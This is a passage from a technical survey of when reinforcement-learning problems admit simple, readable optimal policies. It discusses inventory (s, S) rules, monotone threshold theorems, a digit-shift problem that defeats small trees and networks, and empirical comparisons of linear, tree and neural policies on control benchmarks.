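| G above its minimum | 11.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

With a fixed charge of 4, the optimal policy is to order enough to bring the stock up to 6 whenever it is below 3. Without the charge, the shop would order up to 6 whenever the stock was below 6.

In this example G has a single low point. Over several periods the fixed charge can create more, and the rule could fail if G rose beyond S and then fell again by more than K. It might then be best to order at a high level of stock but not at a lower one. Scarf ruled this out with a property called K-convexity. A function f is K-convex if, for all y ≤ y′ and all θ between 0 and 1,

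f(θy + (1 − θ)y′) ≤ θf(y) + (1 − θ)(K + f(y′))

When K = 0, K-convexity is ordinary convexity. When K is positive, the function can have several dips, but above s, moving to a later dip never saves more than the fixed charge. The proof works backwards from the last period, showing that if the cost of the later periods is K-convex, the cost from the current period is too.

### Checking the inventory conditions

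A modeller doesn't need to calculate G over many periods to use the theorem. It is enough to check the following conditions:

- The ordering cost is a fixed charge plus a constant price per unit.
- The expected holding and shortage cost is convex, which means that each extra unit of surplus or shortage costs at least as much as the one before.
- A shortage costs more per unit and period than the price of a unit.
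- There is no limit on the size of an order.

The shop meets all four conditions. It pays a constant price of 1 per unit, each unit of shortage costs 5 and each unit of surplus costs 1, the shortage cost is higher than the price, and the shop can order any amount. *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* extends the result to an unlimited number of periods and reports similar results when deliveries arrive late.

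Quantity discounts from the supplier make the ordering cost concave, which breaks one of the conditions. *On the Optimality of Generalized (s, S) Policies* proves that a more general version of the (s, S) rule is optimal in this case, but only for certain distributions of demand.

If shortages cost little, the best policy may be simpler still. Feinberg and Liang (2016), in *Structure of Optimal Policies to Periodic-Review Inventory Models with Convex Costs*, worked out every case. Suppose a unit costs 10 and a waiting customer costs 4 per period. With no closing date, the shop should never order if the discount factor γ is at most 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, and an (s, S) policy is optimal if γ is higher. With γ = 0.9 and a fixed closing date, the shop should follow (s, S) rules at first and stop ordering for the last two periods, because a unit bought with two periods left saves at most 4 + 0.9 × 4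 = 7.6, which is less than its price.

A lump-sum penalty for any shortage breaks convexity because the first missing unit costs more than the second. *The Optimality of (s, S) Policies for a Stochastic Inventory Problem* argues that an (s, S) policy is still optimal if larger demands are never more likely than smaller ones. *Optimality conditions for an (s, S) policy* (2002) disputes that proof's claim of K-convexity. Feinberg and Liang note that later authors also filled gaps in Scarf's original proof and in two of the papers that extended it.

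### A limit on order size

A limit on the size of an order has the most instructive effects. Rossi, Chen and Tarim (2023), in *On the stochastic inventory problem under order capacity constraints*, discuss a known example in which demand is 6 in 95% of periods and 7 in the rest, the fixed charge is 22 and no order can exceed 9. The optimal orders are:

| Stock | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
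|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

No single pair (s, S) produces these orders, because the target is 6, 9 or 12 depending on the stock. From a stock of 0, the shop orders 9 and usually sells 6, which leaves 3. It then orders another 9, sells 6 and has 6 left for the third period, so two full orders last three periods. The policy is still easy to read, with three pairs of numbers instead of one.

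For more than 20 years, researchers didn't know whether the optimal policy always had one continuous range of stock levels at which to order. Rossi and colleagues found a counterexample in which orders are capped at 41 and demand comes in large lumps. In the first period, the optimal policy orders at stock levels up to 601, orders nothing from 602 to 615, orders the full 41 from 616 to 618, and orders nothing above that.

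Such cases seem to be rare. Rossi and colleagues found no others in 9,720 test problems with a limit, and no period needed more than six pairs. They also tested a rule with a single pair, which orders up to S or as close to it as the limit allows. Its cost was never more than about 2% above the optimum, and the average excess was below 0.3% for every type of demand. So when a condition fails, the modeller loses the guarantee but may lose very little performance. With a tolerance of ε = 3% of the optimal cost, the one-pair rule would match the optimum in all these problems.

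### Thresholds

Many other problems have states that run from bad to good, such as the condition of a machine, and actions that run from low to high. A policy is monotone if the action never falls as the state rises. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out that with two actions, a monotone policy takes action 1 below some threshold state and action 2 from there on. The threshold alone describes the whole policy. With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ policies, but only 101 are monotone.

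Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process*, lists the textbook conditions that guarantee a monotone optimal policy for a discounted problem:

1. For each action, the reward never falls as the state rises.
2. For each action, a higher state makes it at least as likely that the next state will be above any given level.
3. The extra reward from a higher action never falls as the state rises.
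4. The extra probability of ending up above any given level, from choosing a higher action, never falls as the state rises.

The third condition is called supermodularity. In symbols, for x′ > x and a′ > a,

r(x′, a′) − r(x′, a) ≥ r(x, a′) − r(x, a)

The fourth condition applies the same idea to the transition probabilities. Together the four conditions make the optimal Q supermodular, so if a higher action is at least as good as a lower one in some state, it is also at least as good in every higher state. The best action therefore never has to fall as the state rises.

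Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2017), in *Computing monotone policies for Markov decision processes*, call the conditions easy to check and give an example. A machine is broken (state 1) or working (state 2), and its operator can replace it (action 1) or carry on (action 2). Replacement costs R and always gives a working machine. Carrying on costs γ (here a cost, not a discount factor) if the machine is broken and nothing if it works. If the operator carries on, a broken machine stays broken and a working one breaks with probability θ.

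Costs are negative rewards, and neither action costs more when the machine works, so the first condition holds. A working machine is also at least as likely to be working next time, whichever action the operator takes, so the second condition holds. Carrying on instead of replacing changes the cost by γ − R for a broken machine and by −R for a working one. Its advantage is therefore greater in the working state, which is the higher one, so the third condition holds. Carrying on also lowers the chance of having a working machine next time by 1 in the broken state and by only θ in the working state, which satisfies the fourth condition. So some optimal policy is monotone, meaning that it never replaces a working machine while leaving a broken one in place. This result is obvious with two states, but the same check works for a machine with 100 levels of wear, where few people could guess the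 answer.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Krishnamurthy gives several problems in which supermodularity fails but the optimal policy is still monotone. In one, an investor chooses among managers who range from cautious to aggressive. The rewards follow an S-shaped curve from prospect theory, a model of how people value gains and losses, so the extra reward from a bolder manager sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the investment grows. Krishnamurthy's weaker condition compares only neighbouring actions. For each pair, the lower action must have the better reward and the better prospects below some state, and the higher action must have both above it. Together with the first two textbook conditions, this guarantees a monotone optimal policy, so the investor should never switch to a more cautious manager as the investment grows.

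Researchers are still proving theorems of this type. *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (2026) proves one for partial-information problems in which the agent can restart a process. The optimal policy is to restart after a certain number of steps, and under a condition like the second one above, this number never rises as the state gets worse. A modeller whose problem doesn't meet one theorem's conditions may therefore find another theorem that applies.

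## A one-variable problem with no simple good policy

The maze theorem guarantees a simple optimal policy, but some other problems provably have no simple policy that performs well. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) describes an MDP whose state is a single number, with two actions and rules that fit on two lines. A good policy for it still has to switch between the actions an enormous number of times.

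### Shifting binary digits

The state s is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The next state is

- 2s mod 1 after action 0
- (2s + 2⁻ᴴ) mod 1 after action 1

where "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. With γ = 0.95, for example, H is 20. A graph of the next state against s has two straight pieces for action 0 and three for action 1. The agent earns 1 whenever s is at least ½, and pays a small fee of 2(γᴴ⁻¹ − γᴴ) for each use of action 1. Every starting state is equally likely.

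The problem is easier to understand with s written in binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Doubling s moves every digit one place to the left, and "mod 1" drops the digit that crosses the point. The first digit after the point is 1 exactly when s is at least ½. So each digit moves one place per step, and gives a reward if it is a 1 when it becomes the first digit.

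Adding 2⁻ᴴ changes digit H of the new state, which was digit H+1 of the old one. If that digit is 0, action 1 turns it into a 1, which brings an extra reward H steps later. If it is 1, action 1 turns it into a 0 and carries a 1 to the left. The optimal policy is therefore to take action 1 if digit H+1 is 0, and action 0 otherwise. The agent could use the carry to turn 01 into 10 and get a reward one step earlier, but the fee discourages this because it is twice the gain.

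The table follows the optimal policy from s = 0.4 with H = 4, so γ is 0.75 and the fee is about 0.21.

| Step | State | First five binary digits | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 01100 | 1 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 0.8625 | 11011 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 10111 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 01110 | 1 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.9625 | 11110 | 1 | 0.79 |

The first action puts a 1 in the fourth place of the next state, and that 1 reaches the front at step 4. From then on, the first digit is always 1.

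### From 32 pieces to two million

With H = 4, the right action depends on the fifth digit, which changes every 1/32. The optimal policy therefore has 32 pieces, each an interval with a single action. At s = 0.40 the right action is 1, and at s = 0.41 it is 0. In general there are 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, so H = 20 gives 2,097,152, each about half a millionth wide.

A test such as "s ≤ 0.4" cuts the line at one point, so a tree with n leaves divides it into at most n pieces. Telgarsky (2016) proves in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that even if the tests use weighted sums of several variables, a tree with k nodes divides any straight line into at most k pieces. A tree that reproduces the optimal policy for H = 20 therefore needs more than two million leaves, whereas a tree of depth 3 has at most eight.

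The large tree could have a depth of only 21, because each test can halve the remaining range. A person could check one decision but could never read the whole policy, as with the tree for a maze with 100 obstacles.

### The 92% theorem

A much simpler policy might still earn nearly as much, as in the slippery maze. Dong and colleagues rule this out. They prove that any piecewise linear policy earning at least 92% of the optimal return needs at least on the order of eᶜᴴ/H pieces, where c is a positive constant. The argument runs as follows:

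1. The shortfall of a policy is the discounted sum of what each of its choices loses, supposing that the agent acts optimally after that choice. In symbols, each choice loses V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)), where the asterisks mark optimal values.
2. Divide the line into 2ᴴ equal intervals. Digit H+1 is 0 in the left half of each interval and 1 in the right half, so a policy that uses one action throughout an interval is wrong in half of it.
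3. In half of the intervals, those where digit H is 1, a wrong choice loses at least 0.366. The average loss in such an interval is therefore at least 0.183.
4. A policy with few pieces changes its action inside only a few intervals. It also can't steer the agent towards the states where it happens to be right, because doubling keeps spreading the agent almost evenly over the line.
5. The policy therefore loses about 0.09 per step on average, or at least 0.088H in total. The optimal return is at most H, so the policy earns less than 92% of it.

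The figures in this proof assume that H is above 500. But the result in step 4 holds for any H, and it leads to a bound that works for smaller problems. If the agent were spread perfectly evenly, it would be above ½ half of the time and would earn H/2 before fees. A policy with z pieces can depart from an even spread only slightly, and its return is at most

H/2 + 2zH²/2ᴴ

With H = 20, the optimal return is about 13.2. A tree with no tests that always takes action 0 earns 10, and a tree with 100 leaves earns less than 10.1. On the normalised scale, the first scores 0.11 and the second at most 0.13, so the extra leaves add very little. Reaching 92% of the optimum takes at least 2,800 pieces.

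With H = 4, the bound is too loose to be useful. Always taking action 0 earns 90% of the optimum, so this small problem illustrates the number of pieces but not the loss.

### Neural networks have the same difficulty

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, so these networks are also piecewise linear. With one number as input, a network with a single hidden layer of d units has at most d + 1 pieces, and one with L such layers has at most (d + 1)ᴸ. If the number of layers is fixed and the width grows only polynomially with H, the number of pieces grows more slowly than eᶜᴴ/H, so these networks also earn less than 92% of the optimum once H is large enough.

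A simple policy might therefore still match the black box. For large H, always taking action 0 earns about 73% of the optimum, and a network of fixed depth and polynomial width earns hardly more, so the expressiveness gap between them is close to zero. A modeller who compared only the tree and the network would correctly report a match but would not learn that a much better policy exists.

Deeper networks can do better. Telgarsky shows that adding layers can multiply the number of times a function goes up and down, while adding units to a layer only adds to it. For any k, he constructs a network with about 2k³ layers and few units in each that no ReLU network with k layers can approximate closely unless it has more than 2ᵏ units. Dong and colleagues point out that a network with H layers could represent the optimal values in their problem by repeating the same calculation in every layer,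 but they found such a design hard to train on a toy problem. A very deep network could therefore have an advantage over every small tree, but training might not produce such a network.

### One test on the right digit

If the input features include digit H+1, a tree with one test is optimal for every H. It takes action 1 if the digit is 0 and action 0 otherwise. A programming language with a rounding function would also be enough, because the optimal policy takes action 1 whenever the whole-number part of 2ᴴ⁺¹ × s is even.

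So the theorem rules out small trees that test the raw state, but it doesn't rule out every short description of a good policy. A claim that no interpretable policy exists has to specify which features and operations the policy may use. In the four-cell grid, replacing the two coordinates with their difference destroyed information that the agent needed. Here the raw state contains all the information, but a few thresholds can't extract it. Pixels in a video game pose a similar problem.

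It is hard to know which feature to supply. Someone who knows that digit 21 decides the action has practically solved the problem already, and a modeller whose search over thresholds failed would have no reason to look at that digit. The example also assumes extremely precise measurement. If a sensor rounded s to three decimal places, digit 21 would be missing from the input to both the network and the tree.

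### A readable model in place of a readable policy

Because the rules are simple, the agent can plan instead of relying on a stored policy. It can use the rules to work out where different sequences of actions lead, then choose the best one. A person could then read the model of the problem, even though nobody could read a list of the resulting actions.

The agent can also plan only k steps ahead and use an approximate value function to judge the states it would reach. Dong and colleagues prove that a function with 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces is then enough for optimal decisions. After k correct choices, k neighbouring digits are all 1, and the function only has to detect this pattern. Each extra step halves the number of pieces but doubles the number of action sequences to compare, at least if the agent tries them all. With H = 20, planning ten steps ahead means 2,048 pieces and about 1,000 sequences,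 while planning 20 steps ahead means two pieces and about a million sequences.

The planner is interpretable in a weaker sense than a small tree is. A person can check the rules and follow the chosen sequence to the rewards it brings, which gives a reason for the action. But checking that no other sequence is better could mean working through all the others, so the planner doesn't meet the standard that a person can trace every decision by hand.

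Control engineers face a similar choice. Limits on the controls or the states turn the optimal rule from a single formula, u = −Kx, into a patchwork of linear formulas, each valid in its own region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the planning horizon and the number of constraints (Karg and Lucia, 2018, *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*). A common alternative, model predictive control, stores only the model and solves a new optimisation problem at every step. Even when the optimal rule has many regions, a simpler policy may still be good, and engineers have methods that approximate the patchwork with fewer regions.

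Planning can be computationally hard even when the rules are simple. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a game. The agent sees the whole list of clauses and can give up at once for a reward of 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time, and earns 1 if they satisfy every clause. The rules are easy to write down, but the best first move depends on whether the puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete question.

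*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, gives an older and still broader result. It describes a family of MDPs with compact rules in which, under a widely believed assumption of complexity theory, no policy written as a polynomial-size circuit (a network of simple logic gates) comes within even a polynomial factor of the optimal return. Small trees, moderately sized networks of any depth and polynomial-time planners can all be written as such circuits, so replacing the readable policy with a black box or a fast planner wouldn't help in these problems.

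### Randomly generated problems

Dong and colleagues also tested how often complicated policies arise without such careful design. They used two methods to generate 1,000 MDPs with one number as the state, two actions, a horizon of ten steps and a reward equal to the state. For each action, the graph of the next state against the current state had only a few straight pieces. With the fully random method, 8.6% of the problems had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. The other method made the graphs fluctuate more, and 68.7% of its problems had an optimal policy with more than 1,000 pieces.

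So the complexity also occurs outside the digit-shift problem, though how often depends heavily on how one generates the problems. These counts are for the optimal policy and don't show how many pieces a policy needs to earn, say, 95% of the optimal return. Many of the pieces may make little difference to the return.

One of the generated problems had an optimal policy with 765 pieces and an optimal Q with about 40,000. Dong and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns values and then picks the action with the highest value. Even with 16,384 hidden units and a million training runs through the problem, it didn't get close to the optimal return. They conclude that the network couldn't approximate the solution well enough. But a single layer of about 800 units can represent a policy with 765 pieces, so the policy's form can't fully explain the failure. DQN had to learn the values,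 which is harder, and it may also have trained poorly. When the agent planned three steps ahead with a learned model, it came close to the optimum using a value network with only 64 hidden units.

A problem with a complicated value function can still have a simple good policy. In another game by Feng and Zhong, the agent has to evaluate a logic circuit and earns a reward if the final output is 1. A good policy is simply to work out any gate whose inputs are ready, but the value of the starting state depends on the circuit's final output, which is much harder to compute. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) criticises the digit-shift problem as too special and the number of pieces as a poor general measure of complexity. It proves that a broader class of problems has simple rules and a complicated optimal Q. As the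 circuit game illustrates, this doesn't show that the policies are complicated too.

### Evidence from realistic tasks

Dong and colleagues suspect that many real problems have simple rules but complicated policies, though their experiments don't establish this. Adding four steps of planning to standard algorithms raised scores considerably on a simulated humanoid robot but helped little on simpler robots. On several other demanding robot tasks, planning sped up learning but no longer helped once an ordinary network had trained for long enough. They report finding no realistic task whose optimal Q a sufficiently large network couldn't represent. They didn't test whether a small tree or program could score as well on those tasks.

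Feng and Zhong measured complexity more directly. On four simulated control tasks, networks of a given size reproduced the rules of motion more accurately than a trained agent's policy, and the policy more accurately than the agent's value function. This fits the idea that policies can be more complicated than the rules, but a simpler policy may achieve the same return as one that is hard to copy.

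Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted the linear pieces that simulated robots passed through under trained policies. Along the path of the final policy, the number of pieces rose by only about 50% during training. It was roughly proportional to the number of units in the network, with a small extra increase for deeper networks, but without the exponential growth with depth that is possible in theory. These networks earned high rewards with nothing close to the rapid growth in pieces seen in the digit-shift problem. But their policies passed through many linear pieces, and we can't tell from the counts how many of those pieces a good policy needs.

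## Simulated robots and video games

For several simulated robots, a linear policy can score as well as a deep network, or better. The tasks are a standard set in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and they mostly reward a robot for moving forwards. They are far too large for exact methods, so the evidence about readable policies comes from the ones people have found.

### Linear policies for walking robots

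In 2017, Rajeswaran and co-workers showed that a gradient method could learn linear policies that complete the standard tasks, as *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* recounts. A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, got high scores with a simpler method. Their policy multiplies the robot's sensor readings x by a table of weights M, so each action is a weighted sum of the readings:

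u = Mx

Their method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), works as follows:

1. Every weight starts at 0.
2. ARS draws several random tables δ of the same shape as M. For each one, it runs the robot once with weights M + νδ and once with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
3. It keeps the b tables whose better run scored highest.
4. It moves M towards the better run of each pair: M ← M + (α/bσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋)δ. Here r₊ and r₋ are the rewards of the two runs, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and α sets the step size.
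5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

ARS also rescales each reading by its average and spread, so readings with large values don't dominate. The policy stays linear, apart from an added constant. Without this rescaling, Mania and colleagues couldn't train Humanoid, a simulated human figure with 17 controls.

The table gives the highest score of any linear policy found in the study, then compares ARS with the best neural-network method after the same number of simulated steps. The network scores are approximate because they were read off charts in earlier papers.

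| Robot | Weights | Best linear policy | Steps | ARS | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 16 | 365 | 1 million | 361 | 120 |
| Hopper | 33 | 3,909 | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 102 | 6,722 | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 |
| Walker2d | 102 | 11,389 | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 |
| Ant | 888 | 5,146 | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,392 | 11,600 | – | – | – |

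The clearest shortfall is on HalfCheetah, where the network scored about 6,500 more than ARS. Another run found a linear policy that scored 6,722, so at least 1,700 of this difference was a search gap. The expressiveness gap for this network is therefore at most about 4,800, but nobody has shown its actual size.

On Walker2d, the linear policy's shortfall disappeared with a longer search. After one million steps, ARS had reached 894, compared with about 3,500 for a neural network. The best linear policy eventually scored 11,389, higher than any result Mania and colleagues had seen in the literature. A modeller who stopped after a million steps could easily have blamed the shortfall on the policy's linear form.

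Neural networks have since reached higher scores on some of these robots. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes scores of about 6,000 on Ant and 11,800 on HalfCheetah as within the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. The linear policies of 2018 scored lower on both, although the versions of the tasks may differ.

The scores also include points for not falling over. Humanoid earns 5 points for every time step it stays up, so standing still for a full run of 1,000 time steps earns almost 5,000. Earlier papers had set the pass mark at 2,500 or 5,280, and a policy that only stood still would pass the lower one. Mania and colleagues raised the mark to 6,000. They also left these points out during training, because ARS otherwise tended to find policies that stood still.

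ARS is fast enough to run many times. On a machine with 48 processors, it took a median of 21 minutes to reach a reward of 6,000 on Humanoid. With 100 random seeds per robot, it succeeded in about 70% of runs on every robot except Walker2d, where it succeeded in about 20%. At that rate, five runs on Walker2d would all fail about a third of the time, even though an excellent linear policy exists.

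*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained linear policies to imitate an expert. They did well on several MuJoCo tasks, but not on the Ant or Humanoid robots within a reasonable training time. Direct search had already found strong linear policies for earlier versions of both robots, so good linear policies probably existed here too and the imitation method failed to find them.

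### Can a person read 6,392 weights?

Whether a linear policy is interpretable depends on the robot. Swimmer's has 16 weights, so a person can work out an action in a few minutes. On Humanoid, each action takes 6,392 multiplications, one per weight, and a run has up to 1,000 actions. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units would need only about 620 weights on HalfCheetah, roughly a tenth as many as Humanoid's linear policy.

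A linear policy of any size has the advantage that a given change in a reading changes the action by the same amount in every state. But the robot's gait also depends on how the actions interact with its body, which a person can't easily predict from the weights. ARS found Humanoid policies that walk backwards, hop on one leg or move in a swirl, though their weight tables all have the same shape. By the standard that a person should be able to trace each decision, I would count the policies for Swimmer and Hopper as interpretable, but not the one for Humanoid.

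### Growing a tree for reward

Decision trees are harder to train than linear maps, because the reward doesn't change smoothly with their thresholds. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by building a new tree in every round. They call the method Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO):

1. The first tree is a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
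2. The current tree acts for 10,000 steps, and a neural network helps to estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected.
3. For each state visited, DTPO calculates new probabilities, which are higher for actions that did well and lower for actions that did badly.
4. A standard tree-building algorithm fits a new tree to these probabilities. DTPO keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective.
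5. Every ten rounds, DTPO tests a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action. The best of these copies is the final policy.

The neural network only guides the training and plays no part in the final policy. Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER, which copied a DQN, and limited both to 16 leaves. They also trained networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. These are average returns over three runs for seven of their 17 tasks:

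| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| CartPole Swing-up | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Frozenlake 12x12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Traffic lights | 28.2 | 26.3 | 29.8 | −37.2 |

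VIPER does badly where its teacher does badly, as in the tiger problem. DTPO needs no teacher but can get stuck, as on Frozenlake. A modeller who runs both and keeps the better tree comes close to the better network on four of these seven tasks. Vos and Verwer count four tasks, out of all 17, on which a tree did better than both networks, though the margins were small.

Whether a tree matches a black box depends as much on the choice of network as on the choice of tree. On the traffic-light task, both trees easily beat the PPO network but fall slightly short of the DQN network. Someone who had trained only PPO would conclude that trees outperform black boxes on this task.

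### From four leaves to 64

Vos and Verwer also varied the size limit and kept the best of six runs at each size. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal performance on CartPole, eight on Frozenlake 4x4 and 16 on Pendulum. For CartPole Swing-up, they say 64 leaves were enough in one part of the paper and 128 in another, presumably because the score was still rising slightly.

CartPole is a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The four-leaf tree tests which way the pole is turning and which way it leans. Its two branches are almost the same and amount to one rule, which is to move the cart towards the side the pole leans to.

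In Swing-up, the pole starts hanging down. The agent has to swing it up, catch it and balance it, and earns more reward when the cart is near the centre of the screen. One tree, trained with a limit of 32 leaves, first divides the track into three parts. If the cart is far to the left, the tree moves it right, unless both the cart and the pole are moving left and the pole leans far to the left. In that case, the tree moves the cart left to stop the pole from falling. The rule for the far right is the mirror image. The rules for the middle, where the agent swings and balances the pole, are longer, and Vos and Verwer concede that the tree may be too large to interpret completely.

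The training did not require this symmetry. A language with a term for "towards the centre" could replace the two outer branches with one, so the number of leaves depends partly on the available features, as in the digit-shift problem. Still, the comparison is a reason not to judge a task by its physics. A modeller who had found the four-leaf tree for CartPole would have had little reason to expect that a different starting position and a slightly different reward would require a tree at least 16 times as large.

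### The cost of converting a policy

Some methods train another kind of policy and then convert it into a small tree. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) measures how much reward is lost in this conversion for two such methods. The first trains a network and distills it into a tree. The second trains a soft tree, where each node uses several features and sends a state partly left and partly right, and then hardens it by restricting each node to one feature and one threshold.

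Their own method, SYMPOL, avoids conversion because the tree makes hard yes-or-no decisions throughout training. The tree that collects reward is therefore the same kind that a person reads at the end. To calculate how to change the tree, SYMPOL treats each decision as if it were a smooth curve, which gives it a slope to follow.

The table shows average returns on three tasks. Node counts include leaves and are averages over the test environments. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the average rewards of the trained policy and the final one, divided by their standard deviation. A value above 0.8 counts as large.

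| Policy | Nodes | CartPole | LunarLander | Pendulum | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 500 | 241 | −191 | 0.31 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 60.3 | 446 | −197 | −1,251 | 3.45 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 291.6 | 476 | −150 | −854 | 2.53 |
| Soft tree | – | 500 | −124 | −310 | 0.04 |
| Hardened soft tree | 16.5 | 128 | −221 | −1,343 | 3.13 |
| SYMPOL tree | 50.5 | 500 | −57 | −323 | −0.02 |

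On Pendulum, hardening the soft tree lowered its return from −310 to −1,343. Distillation also did badly. At least 531 points of the distilled depth-8 tree's 663-point shortfall were a search gap, because the class of depth-8 trees includes SYMPOL's higher-scoring trees, which have a depth of at most 7.

SYMPOL's search probably misses better trees on Pendulum too. Vos and Verwer's 16-leaf VIPER trees averaged −207 using only two actions, full torque left and full torque right. If the task is otherwise the same, a small tree can come within about 20 points of the network. VIPER is a distillation method, so distillation doesn't always fail on Pendulum, though restricting the actions to two may have made the teacher easier to copy.

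In grid worlds, where the agent tests for the presence of objects, SYMPOL's trees did about as well as networks and sometimes better. In one of these, DistShift, the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal. Networks and trees all solved it with equal returns, which hid a fault that was easy to spot by reading the SYMPOL tree. The agent hadn't learned to look for the goal. It kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and it avoided stepping into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the tree and the black-box policies all failed. They then retrained SYMPOL with random positions, and the new tree solved the modified versions.

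### Forty thousand distilled policies

Kohler and colleagues covered many more tasks and policy classes in their 2025 comparison. They took expert networks from a public collection, distilled them into about 40,000 simpler policies, and recorded each one's reward, time per action and size in bytes. The policies belonged to 15 classes:

- linear maps
- ordinary decision trees of five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
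- oblique trees, whose tests combine several features, of the same five sizes
- networks of four sizes, from two layers of 2 units to two layers of 16

Kohler and colleagues tried three methods on eight classic control problems, four MuJoCo robots and four Atari games: copying the teacher only in states that the teacher visits, DAgger, and DAgger with VIPER's weights. DAgger clearly beat the first method.

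On the classic control problems, the simple policies almost always matched their teachers. On the robots and Atari games, they fell short on average even with the best imitation method. Small networks tended to earn the most on classic control and trees on Atari, so no class was best everywhere. Kohler and colleagues discuss four tasks in detail:

| Task | Inputs | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
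| LunarLander | 8 | 200 | Simpler policies lose no reward up to a point; a small network offers the best trade-off |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3,000 | Some fairly interpretable policies pass |
| Pong | 20 | 14 | Only policies above a certain level of interpretability pass; a tree offers the best trade-off |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,000 | No policy passes |

A policy can pass without matching the black box. On HalfCheetah, a policy that barely passes scores about a third of the 8,898 that an expert network from the same collection reached in a later study.

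The Seaquest result is weak evidence that no readable policy exists. All the policies were learned by imitation, and only about 400 of the 40,000 were for Atari games.

Kohler and colleagues also tried to predict how interpretable the good policies for a task would be. They fitted a statistical model to features of the tasks, such as episode length and the teacher's reward. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance for time per action and 36% for size. A modeller knows this number in advance and so could use it as a check. But each extra input adds terms to a linear map or a network by construction, whether or not a good policy needs it. The sample also had only 16 tasks, and the digit-shift problem shows that every small tree can fail even when there is only one variable.

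### Pruning large trees

Another way to get a small tree is to prune a large one. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them in three ways. One method uses only a depth limit, and another uses only how mixed the actions in a node are. The third counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes and runs the policy again. If the reward has dropped too far, it restores the nodes and tries removing fewer. This third method did best on most tasks, because some rarely visited nodes turned out to be crucial.

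These are the rewards before pruning:

| Task | Network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The LunarLander tree scored higher than its teacher and passed the standard mark of 200, so trees can land the craft if they are large enough. SYMPOL's much smaller trees scored −57. We can't tell from these results whether the size limit or the search caused the low score.

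Ringer and Tokic attribute the loss on HalfCheetah and Walker2d to the limit of 1,024 leaves. But on earlier versions of these robots, Mania and colleagues had found linear policies with only 102 weights that scored 6,722 and 11,389 respectively. A tree takes the same action for every state in a leaf, whereas a running robot probably needs forces that vary smoothly, which a linear policy can provide with far fewer numbers. A modeller who tried only trees might conclude that an interpretable policy has to lose half the reward.

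For most tasks, pruning had little effect at first and then caused a sharp drop. On CartPole, the tree went from eight leaves to six without losing reward, although Vos and Verwer's tree shows that four are enough. On LunarLander with continuous actions, the trace is less regular:

| Leaves | Reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 52% |
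| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |

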